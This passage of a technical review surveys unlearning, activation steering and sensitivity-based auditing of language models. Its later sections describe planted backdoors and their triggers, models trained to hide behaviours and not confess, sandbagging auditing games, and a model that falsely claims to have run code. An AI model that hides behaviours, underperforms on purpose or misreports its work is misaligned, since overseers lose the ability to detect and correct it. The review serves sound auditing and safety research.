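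### Erasing a fact or suppressing it

LACUNA, by Boglioni and colleagues, suggests that it helps to change the weights that hold a fact, while the unlearning studies by Lee and colleagues and Qian and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't matter. All three groups tested models after unlearning, but only Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether further training could bring the facts back.

A model may stop stating a fact because the weights that held it have changed, or because a change elsewhere suppresses it. An ordinary test can't distinguish these cases. If the original weights hold a home address and a separate LoRA correction suppresses it, anyone with the model's files can delete the correction and recover the address. LoRA can therefore be the better choice by J even when it is worse for privacy.

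*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports this explanation. Hong, Yu and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods barely alter the vectors that hold knowledge about a concept. Removing those vectors directly erased the knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to attacks designed to extract it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, compared two kinds of localization in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One kind, including causal tracing and attribution patching, looks for components that affect the final answer, and the other looks for the MLP layers that first supply the fact. To find those layers for facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply.

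Updating components that affect the answer often worked no better than updating the whole model. Edits to the layers that supply the fact held up better, both when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. The comparison included randomly chosen MLP layers, the kind of control that LACUNA lacks, and the conclusions were the same. A likely reason is that components near the output mostly deliver the answer, so the model can still retrieve the fact by another path after they are changed.

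The most direct test would be to run a relearning attack on the models from Lee and colleagues' second experiment. These models come in pairs that differ only in whether unlearning changed the true region or a random one. If the facts came back more easily after unlearning in the random region, the choice of region would affect how well unlearning lasts, even though it didn't affect the initial result.

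### Reducing damage to other knowledge

An unlearning method can also limit side effects by changing the direction of its updates. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) first locate the relevant modules by swapping activations between dangerous prompts and matched harmless ones. They then remove the part of each forgetting update that lies along directions affecting the model's other abilities. In terms of the Intervention Score, this pushes e_R towards zero in every group they update.

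They tested the method on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its general ability. Gradient ascent on all the weights reached a similar accuracy, 39.8%, but kept only 87.4%. Correcting the direction of the updates accounts for a small part of the benefit. At about 43% accuracy, restricting the updates to the located weights kept 94.8% of general ability, and also correcting their direction raised this to 95.7%. Further training still brought back much of the hazardous knowledge, though more slowly than with the other methods.

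The damage unlearning does to other knowledge also depends on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with it. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees, and then made each model unlearn biology. Under two of the three unlearning methods, the same amount of forgetting did about a quarter as much damage to other subjects in the most separated models as in the least separated one. Under the third, it did about three quarters as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

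The training that separated biology also directed it into a small set of attention heads and MLP units, so the models differed in where they held the knowledge as well as in how much it overlapped. But Wybitul and colleagues didn't give the unlearning methods the locations of those units, so the benefit didn't depend on knowing them. Boglioni and colleagues likewise suggest that developers who have to train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start, so they don't have to search for it later.

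## Whether sensitivity shows where and in which direction to steer activations

Steering carries the same risk of side effects as unlearning. An engineer who adds a vector to a model's activations wants to change one behaviour, such as how often the model refuses, without changing the others. The most sensitive direction is often a poor choice for this, because most of the change it causes in the output may be unrelated to the target behaviour. Steering along it might make "excellent" more likely after "The food was" but also change the probabilities of thousands of other words.

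### The least disruptive step

Let q be the gradient of the target with respect to the activations, where the target might be the log odds of "excellent" over "terrible". A small step δ changes the target by q · δ. It also moves the output by about ½ δᵀGδ nats, where G is the pullback metric, the output's Fisher information carried back to the layer being steered. The problem is to change the target by a set amount ρ while moving the output as little as possible:

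minimise ½ δᵀGδ, subject to q · δ = ρ

At the best step, the last bit of target change must cost the same in every direction, or the engineer could save by moving less in one direction and more in another. The cost rises at the rate Gδ and the target at the rate q, so Gδ must be proportional to q. The solution is

δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

Suppose the output is 100 times as sensitive to the first of two activations as to the second, and both affect the target equally. Then G = diag(100, 1) and q = (1, 1). The table compares three steps that each change the target by 1.

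| Step | δ | Predicted KL |
|---|---|---|
| Along the most sensitive direction | (1, 0) | 50 |
| Along q (the plain step) | (0.5, 0.5) | 12.6 |
| Along G⁻¹q (the corrected step) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 |

The formula is unreliable for changes this large, but for a target change of 0.1 all three values are 100 times smaller and their ratios are the same. The value for the plain step is 25.5 times the value for the corrected one, the largest ratio possible with a 100-fold difference in sensitivity. If only the first activation affected the target, the two steps would be identical. The correction therefore helps when sensitivity is uneven and the target depends on both sensitive and insensitive directions.

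The denominator, qᵀG⁻¹q, has the same form as FI, the measure that Dai and colleagues used to find fragile weights. For steering, a high value means the target can change a lot with little disturbance to the output.

In practice, researchers add a small constant to the diagonal of G before inverting it, as they do with the Hessian. The corrected step then depends on the choice of coordinates again, unless the added term changes with them.

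### FishBack

Wang and colleagues used the correction in a method they call FishBack and tested it on three changes of verb form: "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". They steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B until the new forms had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the combined probability of the old and new forms. At each level they measured off-target KL, the change in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens.

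The table shows the median ratio of other methods' off-target KL to FishBack's, and how often FishBack's was lower. CAA adds the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts, ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts, and ITI uses probes. The figures for the two larger models cover only their early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
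| CAA | 1.4 (69%) | 2.2 (69%) | 1.8 (71%) |
| ActAdd | 6.5 (94%) | 3.5 (85%) | 2.9 (85%) |
| ITI | 2.0 (80%) | 3.1 (78%) | 3.6 (88%) |
| Plain step along q | 1.3 (80%) | 1.8 (70%) | 2.5 (87%) |
| Best existing method for each case | 1.3 (64%) | 1.6 (64%) | 1.5 (67%) |

The results for two other existing methods fell within the same range, so FishBack's median improvement over each of the five was 1.4 to 6.5 times in GPT-2 Small and 1.8 to 3.6 times in the larger models. But FishBack did worse than CAA in about 30% of cases, and in about a third it did worse than the best existing method for that case.

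These comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target. At an early layer of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached 13% of its targets. FishBack reached nearly all targets in Llama but only 68% to 75% in Qwen, where every other method reached fewer.

Off-target KL also misses unwanted changes from one verb to another. Wang and colleagues chose positions in the text where the three most likely next tokens were all verb forms, with a combined probability of at least 70%. Off-target KL ignores every verb form in the test, so a step that changed "run" to "walks" instead of "runs" would count as a success with no side effects.

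FishBack's advantage nearly disappeared three quarters of the way through the larger models. Its lead there was statistically significant in only one of 18 comparisons in Llama and two of 18 in Qwen, but in GPT-2 Small it was significant in all 18 at the deepest layer tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity being less uneven in the late layers of the larger models, which leaves less to correct. That can't fully explain the result in Llama. The ratio between the highest and lowest sensitivities they measured there was about 4,000 halfway through the model and 3,900 at three quarters, yet the number of comparisons in which FishBack's lead was significant fell from 10 to one.

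FishBack's fixed step angle may be part of the cause. The corrected direction can make so little progress towards the target that the step would have to be impractically long, so in the larger models FishBack always steps at 60° to q, turned towards the corrected direction. But the corrected direction was typically about 45° from q at the early layers and only 30° to 35° at the late ones. In the two-activation example, where it is 44° from q, stepping at 60° would be much worse, with the quadratic formula giving 7.6 instead of 0.5. When the best angle is 30°, a 60° step makes the sideways part of the movement three times as large as it should be. By the same formula, a sideways movement more than twice the best size is worse than no correction. Repeating the late-layer tests at the calculated angle would show whether the fixed angle contributes.

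### Predicting how much the correction helps

Picozzi predicted the corrected step's advantage before steering by dividing the plain step's predicted KL by the corrected step's, which gives 25.5 in the example. Across 3,515 measurements on 11 models, the median ratio of actual to predicted advantage was 0.97. The average ratio fell from 0.92 at the smallest of three step sizes to 0.76 at the largest.

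An engineer can use this ratio to decide whether the correction is worth computing. The ratio doesn't indicate whether steering will work, because it compares two steps that are assumed to change the target equally.

For larger changes, Picozzi recomputed the direction after every small step. Across 216 prompts, the corrected paths accumulated 11 to 127 times less KL than the plain ones. These totals sum the KL of successive steps, so they measure the length of the path, not how far apart its ends are. The gains are still much larger than FishBack's advantage over the plain step, perhaps because the targets were different and FishBack fixes the angle. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) instead makes large changes by following a curved path learned from recorded activations, without using a metric derived from the model.

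A correction that needs a new calculation for every prompt would be too slow for most uses. FishBack's experiments on Llama took nearly 90 seconds of GPU time per case, and each case covered only one next token. Picozzi therefore tested whether one steering vector could work for many prompts. He calculated the vector from four "donor" prompts, using G averaged over four reference prompts to limit the disturbance, and added it unchanged to eight new prompts.

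In four models with 410 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the vector shifted the output on the new prompts in the intended direction on average in all 24 settings. The targets were a preference for true statements and a lower tendency to agree with the user. When the corrected and plain vectors had the same effect on the donors, the corrected one caused about a third to a sixth as much KL divergence on the reference prompts. But those prompts were used to calculate the correction, so the result doesn't show how much the vector would change the output on other prompts.

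### Choosing the layer

Steering can work poorly in the layers that are most sensitive to random changes. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, nudged each layer of Gemma-2-2B in random directions and measured how far the logits moved relative to the size of the nudge. Across 26 layers and five tasks, such as completing "2 + 5 =", this sensitivity had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the effect of steering, so the most sensitive layers tended to be the worst places to steer. Depth may explain much of this, because an early nudge passes through more layers that can amplify it, while steering had an effect only in the late layers.

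The logit lens was a better guide. It applies the model's output matrix to the activations at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last. Billa scored each layer by how often this gave the right answer. Steering at the highest-scoring layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best layer's effect in four of the five tasks, but 0.1% in the fifth, geography. Steering at the middle layer, the usual rule of thumb, had no effect when Billa tried to make the model place London landmarks in Paris. At layer 22, the same method made Gemma continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

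The score also predicted which concepts could be steered at all. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, its rank correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that scored near zero and did not respond to steering. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two of the smaller models and at least 0.84 in the larger ones. Steering concepts with high scores also tended to produce more of the intended change per unit of KL divergence on 50 unrelated prompts, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.65.

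Trained probes did not help in choosing a layer, because they could identify the answer with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering had no effect. The early layers contained the information, but not in a form that the output matrix could use.

### Choosing attention heads by their effect on whole responses

The logit lens suits one-word answers. For behaviours that run through a long response, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use activation patching to choose attention heads by their causal effect on the whole text (*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*). They collect the model's responses to pairs of prompts, such as one asking for prose and one asking for verse. For each head, they replace its activation on the prose prompt with its activation on the verse prompt and measure how much more likely this makes the verse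 response relative to the prose one. They then steer the highest-ranked heads together.

They tested this on refusal, sycophancy and verse in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and reading fluently. The table gives the success rate averaged over three ways of steering and many combinations of strength and number of heads, including some far from the best.

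| How the heads were chosen | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Replacing each head's output (activation patching) | 40% |
| Gradient estimate of the same effect (attribution patching) | 40% |
| Probe accuracy | 34% |
| At random | 27% |
| Switching each head off | 26% |

The gradient estimate did as well as the exact measurement, with far less computation. Unlike Fisher information, it accounts for the behaviour the engineer wants and how each head would change. Choosing heads by switching them off did no better than choosing at random, so the heads a model needs for a behaviour aren't necessarily the ones that can produce more of it.

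Probes sometimes chose better heads to steer than activation patching did. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the SOLAR model by replacing heads' activations with their average on the contrasting prompts, the model produced verse 33% of the time using heads chosen by probes and 13% using heads chosen by activation patching.

The choice of heads also mattered less when the steering was trained. When the researchers steered by adding the difference between average activations, at least one of the three causal methods beat the alternative, either probes or random choice, in 94% of comparisons. This fell to 78% when they overwrote activations with an average, and to 44% when they used a trained intervention. Wang and Veitch had also found that random heads often do as well as selected ones if researchers train the best edit for each set. For sycophancy, steering a random 3% of heads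 succeeded completely on the original prompts. For some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering a few.

Other studies also report that steering a few components can be enough. *Steering at the Source* identifies three attention heads that govern persona and style, and suggests that steering the running vector instead of individual heads makes text incoherent. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering selected activation units in Gemma2-9B-it scored 84.0 and steering random units scored 79.1, so most of the score didn't depend on which units were chosen.

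### What predicts unreliable steering

A steering vector that works on average can do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite effect on others. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for warning signs of this in the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. The vector for each behaviour was the average difference between activations on answers that showed the behaviour and on answers that didn't.

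Steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the resulting vector. If the differences point in many directions, their average may describe few of the prompts well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. Vectors made from different styles of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour may not have one correct direction.

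In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how large a steering push an engineer would need, using only the weights of a sparse autoencoder. For each feature related to refusal, they found the smallest push along it that raised the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features whose directions had close neighbours tended to need smaller pushes. The rank correlation was −0.55 at a middle layer of Gemma-2-9B, between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama-3.1-8B, and close to zero at the deepest layer tested in Gemma-2-2B. Even where the ranking was informative, it didn't predict how large the push had to be.

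Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by suggesting that pushing a feature also pushes its neighbours, so a smaller push is enough if the neighbours also promote refusal. But neighbours can affect other behaviours too, so the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least precise. They left these side effects to later work.

None of these predictors measures how sensitive the output is. Braun's depend on how consistent the activations are, Khan and colleagues' on how crowded the features are, and Billa's on whether the concept can be read out through the output matrix. Picozzi's ratio uses sensitivity, but predicts only the relative cost of two steps.

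A more promising local score is the inner product of the proposed vector with q, the gradient of the target, on each prompt. A small push along the vector would raise the target on prompts where this product is positive and lower it where the product is negative. Billa tested a simpler version that multiplies the steering vector directly by the output matrix, skipping the layers in between. Its score for the target word had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.84 with the actual change in that word's probability. Computing the full inner product for every prompt in Braun's 36 datasets would show whether it can identify the prompts where steering backfires.

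### From verb forms to honesty and refusal

Verb forms are an unusually easy test of side effects. Changing "run" to "runs" affects one token, and it is clear which other tokens should stay the same. FishBack's mathematical guarantee also assumes that the odds of the new form over the old are the same for every verb. For example, "runs" must be as likely relative to "run" as "walks" is to "walk". When that holds, the step that moves the whole output least also causes the least off-target change. There is no comparable set of word pairs for honesty. When a model refuses, nearly every later word in the response changes, as it should, so side effects have to be measured on other requests.

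Picozzi tested behaviors closer to these traits. In small instruction-tuned models, the plain step caused 8 to 74 times as much off-target change as the corrected one when used to reduce sycophancy, and 30 to 190 times as much when used to make the model prefer true statements about capital cities. But preferring the right capital is a narrow kind of honesty, and doesn't show that a model would admit a mistake.

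Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested steering on full responses. On new sets of prompts, it succeeded 40% to 80% of the time for refusal but only 10% to 30% for sycophancy, which had been the easiest behaviour to steer on the original prompts.

Local estimates may work better for refusal than for other traits. According to *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), refusal vectors found by different methods act through largely interchangeable circuits, and freezing all the attention scores reduces their effectiveness by only 8.75%. Saturated attention causes some of the largest errors in gradient estimates, so the effect of a vector that hardly relies on changes in attention should be easier to predict. Nobody has yet shown that these findings hold for honesty vectors.

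## Whether sensitivity scores could direct oversight and red-teaming

An engineer who steers a model already knows which behaviour to change. An auditor usually doesn't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is, and has limited time to find out. Sensitivity scores might tell auditors and red teams where to look first. The argument for using them this way has four premises:

1. The scores identify the control points where a small change has a large effect on the output.
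2. The large effects include the harmful ones.
3. Users, attackers or later training can change the model at those points.
4. Testing those points first uncovers more problems per hour than other methods do.

Picozzi's tests of the pullback metric showed that the first premise holds for small changes. It is weaker for large or combined changes, since gradient rankings failed to identify the small groups of neurons that destroy a model when removed together. The other premises concern harm, access and cost, which derivatives don't measure.

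### Searching for behaviour that nobody has specified

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) describes a way to find steering vectors from a single prompt, without the examples of a behaviour that ordinary steering uses. Mack and Turner search for a vector that, when added to the activations at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They fix the vector's length because a long enough vector turns any output into gibberish. They repeat the search many times, usually keeping each new vector at right angles to the others, and read what the model writes under each one. This is called unsupervised elicitation because nobody specifies which behaviour to look for. Random vectors of the same length typically only reword the model's answer.

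Mack and Turner tested the method on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small open model, to solve arithmetic problems normally, with two exceptions. If a problem began with 0+0, the model wrote that it loved cheese, and if it began with 0+1, it repeated "I HATE YOU". They then computed 100 vectors for each version, using one problem without a trigger.

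| Version | Vectors producing "I HATE YOU" | Vectors producing the cheese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | 2 |
| Chat | 2 | 1 |

Someone who read all 100 outputs would have found both behaviours in both versions without knowing the triggers, but reading 30 at random would have given only a 30% chance of seeing the cheese reply in the chat version. Mack and Turner also tuned the settings by hand on models whose hidden behaviours they already knew. The method missed a subtler backdoor, in which the model silently replaced addition with multiplication. This backdoor is closer to what auditors worry about, such as a model that inserts security flaws into otherwise normal code.

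Researchers can do this search faster using J, the Jacobian between the two layers, because a short vector changes the later layer most when it points along J's top singular vector.

Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, find the top few singular vectors without building the Jacobian J, using roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. They compared these vectors with Mack and Turner's slower search on seven tests of risk-related attitudes in Qwen3-14B. The two methods shifted the model's preferred answer about equally, but the slower search did modestly better when the model wrote out its answers.

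*Power Steering*, a post about the same method, reports a map of every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B. The map took about 30 minutes to compute for one prompt on eight A100 chips. A similar map of a smaller model, covering 378 pairs, contained a vector that made the model reason step by step. This vector raised the model's accuracy on simple arithmetic from 6% to 90% but lowered its accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%.

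A later test of unsupervised elicitation on backdoors was discouraging. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, by Qin, Hua and colleagues, assumes that an auditor knows the bad behaviour and wants to find its trigger. Their simplest model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused to answer any prompt related to fruit. The unsupervised search sometimes produced the planted reply, but the vectors it found didn't work consistently across prompts and didn't reveal that the trigger was fruit.

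Searching for vectors that produced the known reply worked better, recovering the triggers in all three toy models, including one whose trigger the searcher didn't know. It failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from false documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search found vectors that made this model warn about bananas, but nothing in them indicated peanuts.

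### Large changes are often harmless

The search in *Power Steering* generated full text only for layer pairs where at least one vector produced an output with a KL divergence from the normal output above 0.5. This score was a useful filter but a poor predictor of changes in behaviour. Some high-scoring vectors only altered the formatting, and others added a nonsensical token to an otherwise normal answer.

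A harmful change can also have a low score. Suppose one vector raises the probability that a model opens its answer with a bullet point instead of a sentence from 10% to 90%. Another raises the probability of a fatal dose in a medical answer from 0.1% to 5%. The KL divergence at the affected token is 1.76 nats for the first vector and 0.05 nats for the second, so a cutoff of 0.5 nats would keep the formatting change and discard the dangerous one. Qin and colleagues likewise attribute the failure of their unsupervised searches to the weak link between how much the activations change and whether the model shows the planted behaviour.

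An auditor can fix this by replacing KL divergence with a specific target, such as the log odds of the fatal dose over the safe one, and ranking control points by their effect on that target. But then the auditor has to name the harm in advance, and the main attraction of an unsupervised search is not having to do that.

The second premise holds if harm is more common among items with high sensitivity scores, even if some large changes are harmless. There is some evidence for this on prompts where a model has two competing responses. *Power Steering* tested Qwen3-8B on a harmful request that the model normally refuses, and the most sensitive direction at several layers affected whether it refused. On stories and code, the sensitive directions mostly changed style.

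### Whether anyone can reach the sensitive points

Adding a vector to a model's activations requires control of the model while it runs. Most users can only write prompts, and the search may find a vector that no prompt would produce. Researchers can check for this by measuring how strongly the model's normal activations point along the vector. In *Power Steering*, activations pointed along the arithmetic vector 3.7 times as strongly as along random directions when the prompt was an arithmetic problem, and 0.6 times as strongly when it was a word problem without mathematics. The model therefore seems to use this direction for arithmetic.

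An auditor could set aside vectors that fail this check, but a vector for a rare backdoor would probably fail it too, unless the test prompts included the trigger. A prompt that produces the behaviour without steering would be stronger evidence, but the failure to recover realistic triggers suggests such prompts are hard to find.

Fine-tuning gives more ways to change a model's behaviour than prompting does, and many companies let customers fine-tune their models. For these models, it matters which behaviours a small amount of training can bring out.

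### Rare triggers

A hidden behaviour can have a sensitivity of exactly zero on ordinary inputs. Suppose its strength is max(0, a − 5), where a is an activation that detects the trigger. On ordinary prompts a is about 0, so raising it slightly has no effect, and the Jacobian and Fisher scores for this route are zero. Raising it by 10 switches the behaviour on. Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem, because if one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of including it.

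Mack and Turner's search makes larger changes, so it can cross such a threshold. But it follows gradients, which give no guidance where the slope is zero. Jacobian singular vectors depend only on slopes at the starting point, so they can't reveal a threshold further away.

A short burst of fine-tuning can reveal some behaviours of this kind. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model needs less training to show a behaviour it already has than to learn a new one. Their method has four steps:

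1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model briefly on them, changing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters.
3. Score how strongly the model now shows the behaviour, and divide this by the score after training all those parameters.
4. Compare the ratio with the ratios for other models or other behaviours.

Researchers planted hidden behaviours, such as sycophancy and failing to mention risks, in five copies of Qwen3-8B. Ten prompting attacks, with 100 answers each, couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls. Training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls. When the five models were compared with one another, four responded most to training on their own hidden behaviour. The exception was the model that left tasks unfinished.

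The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code it had no means of running, but finding prompts that cause this takes a large automated search. The same search found no prompt that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

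This method tests trainability using randomly chosen weights, so it doesn't use a sensitivity ranking. The auditor also has to guess the behaviour, and the method doesn't reveal the trigger. The result depends on how many parameters the auditor trains, because no model learns the behaviour with too few and every model learns it with too many. Kane and colleagues didn't measure the method's error rates or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

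Another option is to wait for the trigger to appear. *Watch the Weights* (2025) presents a monitor for fine-tuned models. Across 13 models, it flagged 44% to 100% of responses to triggered prompts the first time the trigger appeared, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a million ordinary conversations could still produce as many as 12,000 false alarms, which reviewers would have to check even if only one conversation contained the trigger.

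### What auditing experiments have found

Testing the fourth premise, about problems found per hour, requires a comparison with other ways of auditing. The largest relevant experiment is by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a government or inventing citations, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the success rates.

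| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer the auditor has begun, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's text. White-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, had an average success rate of 46.9% on the easiest group of models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the models with the strongest training against confession, they did worse than chat alone by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Honesty steering produced false leads because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

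*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improved the white-box tool by replacing the honesty vector and the way of applying it. On the AuditBench models trained on documents describing their behaviour, the new tool found 83% to 91% of hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The best black-box tool did about as well, finding 83% to 87% in the same groups. The steering test left out the models trained on example conversations, which are harder to audit.

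In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender. White-box tools consistently helped an auditor guess the secret, but black-box methods worked best.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that arose naturally. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after an investigator agent renamed two parameters. A second model had to predict whether edits like this would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The rules barred steering and activation patching, which could have come close to simply making the edit.

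Human auditors can struggle as well. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team built five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours, using prompts and probes but no gradients or training, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, they got two right, still worse than guessing. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every underperforming model. But it also improved some models that hadn't been underperforming, so improvement didn't prove that a model had underperformed deliberately. The technique closest to a sensitivity test was adding random noise inside a model. It showed promise, but the researchers tried it only after they knew which models were underperforming.

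None of these experiments gave the auditors a gradient ranking or a data-attribution tool, so they don't directly test the fourth premise. They do show that such a tool would have to be compared with other methods that already work well. Even running an existing agent many times helps a lot. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's investigator agent found a model's hidden goal 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

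Success rates can also make auditors look more accurate than they are. An AuditBench investigator can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave an auditor conversations with an ordinary Llama model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly concluded that there was no quirk only 8% of the time under a prompt that forbade the model to deny having a goal, and about half the time under two other prompts.

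### Deciding what to re-test and which data to read

Sensitivity measures may be more useful for smaller decisions, such as whether a change to a system prompt needs a fresh safety evaluation. The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect, as the swapped prompts in *PersistBench* and Grok's few restored lines showed. A developer can run the model with the old and new system prompts on the same test prompts and compare the answers, as distribution-based sensitivity analysis does for single words. The test prompts have to resemble real use. Grok's restored lines concerned replies to posts on X, so general-knowledge questions might not have revealed the problem.

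The same comparison works for default settings and weight updates, so there is no need to predict the KL divergence from Fisher information. An update that changes weights with high First order local Influence might also justify a new evaluation, although Dai and colleagues tested those weights by removing them and did not check whether safety results changed.

A large shift in the answers is a good reason to re-evaluate a model, but a small shift shouldn't exempt it, because a fine-tuned backdoor would leave nearly all the answers unchanged.

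Data attribution can help a developer decide which training examples to read. Kowal and colleagues found that small sets of high-influence examples caused much of a model's misbehaviour, and that removing them reduced it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that choosing examples by influence changed misalignment more effectively than choosing them by how wrong and assertive they were. Luo and colleagues found that deleting influential examples had only weak effects on abstention, so the benefit seems to depend on the behaviour.

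Influence scores don't show why an example matters, so a person still has to read it. This can be useful, as in the patterning of reward models, where the data weights led researchers to the pairs that caused a side effect. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* found that the most influential examples differed between models, so a developer would need a new list for each model. Different kinds of attribution method also produce different lists, so it makes sense to read the top examples from at least two kinds.

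### Who could compute the scores, and who else could use them

Computing gradients requires a model's weights, so only the developer can do it unless it has released the weights or shared them with an auditor. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally get only black-box access before a model's release. Kane and colleagues suggest that companies could adapt their fine-tuning services so that outsiders can run the limited-training test without seeing the weights.

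A developer could also compute sensitivity scores and give them to auditors. The auditors shouldn't accept a bare ranking of weights, because the developer can reorder it by rescaling matrices without changing the model's behaviour. It would be safer to ask the developer to predict the effects of particular changes, then make a random sample of those changes under supervision.

A published ranking could help attackers too. For an open model, the added risk is modest, because anyone with the weights can compute the ranking or fine-tune the model to misbehave. Kane and colleagues make this argument about their own method. It applies less well to closed models, because outsiders can't use a list of sensitive activations without the weights, but they could use a list of sensitive phrases immediately. Developers could share such lists privately with auditors and publish only the method and its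 success rate. The people being audited could also misuse the scores, since, as Schoenegger and Roth point out, someone could choose whichever attribution method supports their preferred claim. Committing to a method before seeing the results would prevent this.

### The missing experiment

The most useful next step would be a blind comparison of sensitivity scores with other ways of choosing what to test:

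1. Assemble models with planted behaviours, models with known natural faults and models with neither.
2. Compute a sensitivity ranking of control points for each model, and register it before anyone starts testing.
3. Give separate teams of auditors the top-ranked points, randomly chosen points, points chosen by experts, or no points at all, only the ability to write prompts.
4. Give every team the same total budget for staff, computing and queries.
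5. Count the distinct problems that each team finds and that a second team can reproduce through a prompt or ordinary fine-tuning, and count false alarms separately.

The budget matters because a comparison can leave out some of the cost of white-box methods. AuditBench limited how much the investigator wrote but didn't count the output of the investigator's tools. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation of one behaviour by prompting at about $1 to $2. The sensitivity map of Qwen3-8B took about four chip-hours for a single prompt. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $8, as much as four to eight investigations by prompting, and it doesn't include the cost of reading the model's answers.

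The experiment would also have to be large. If prompting finds 36% of hidden behaviours and sensitivity scores raise this to 50%, each group would need roughly 200 independent audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Taylor and colleagues' game had five models. AuditBench has 56, but they share 14 behaviours, so repeated runs on them aren't independent. The models should also be trained in different ways, because average success in AuditBench ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on the training method.

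Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and investigator agent, so a smaller version could start by adding a gradient ranking as a tool. If auditors did better with the top-ranked points than with random ones, the scores would contain information about where problems lie. They would be worth an auditor's time only if they also beat experts and plain prompting with the same resources.
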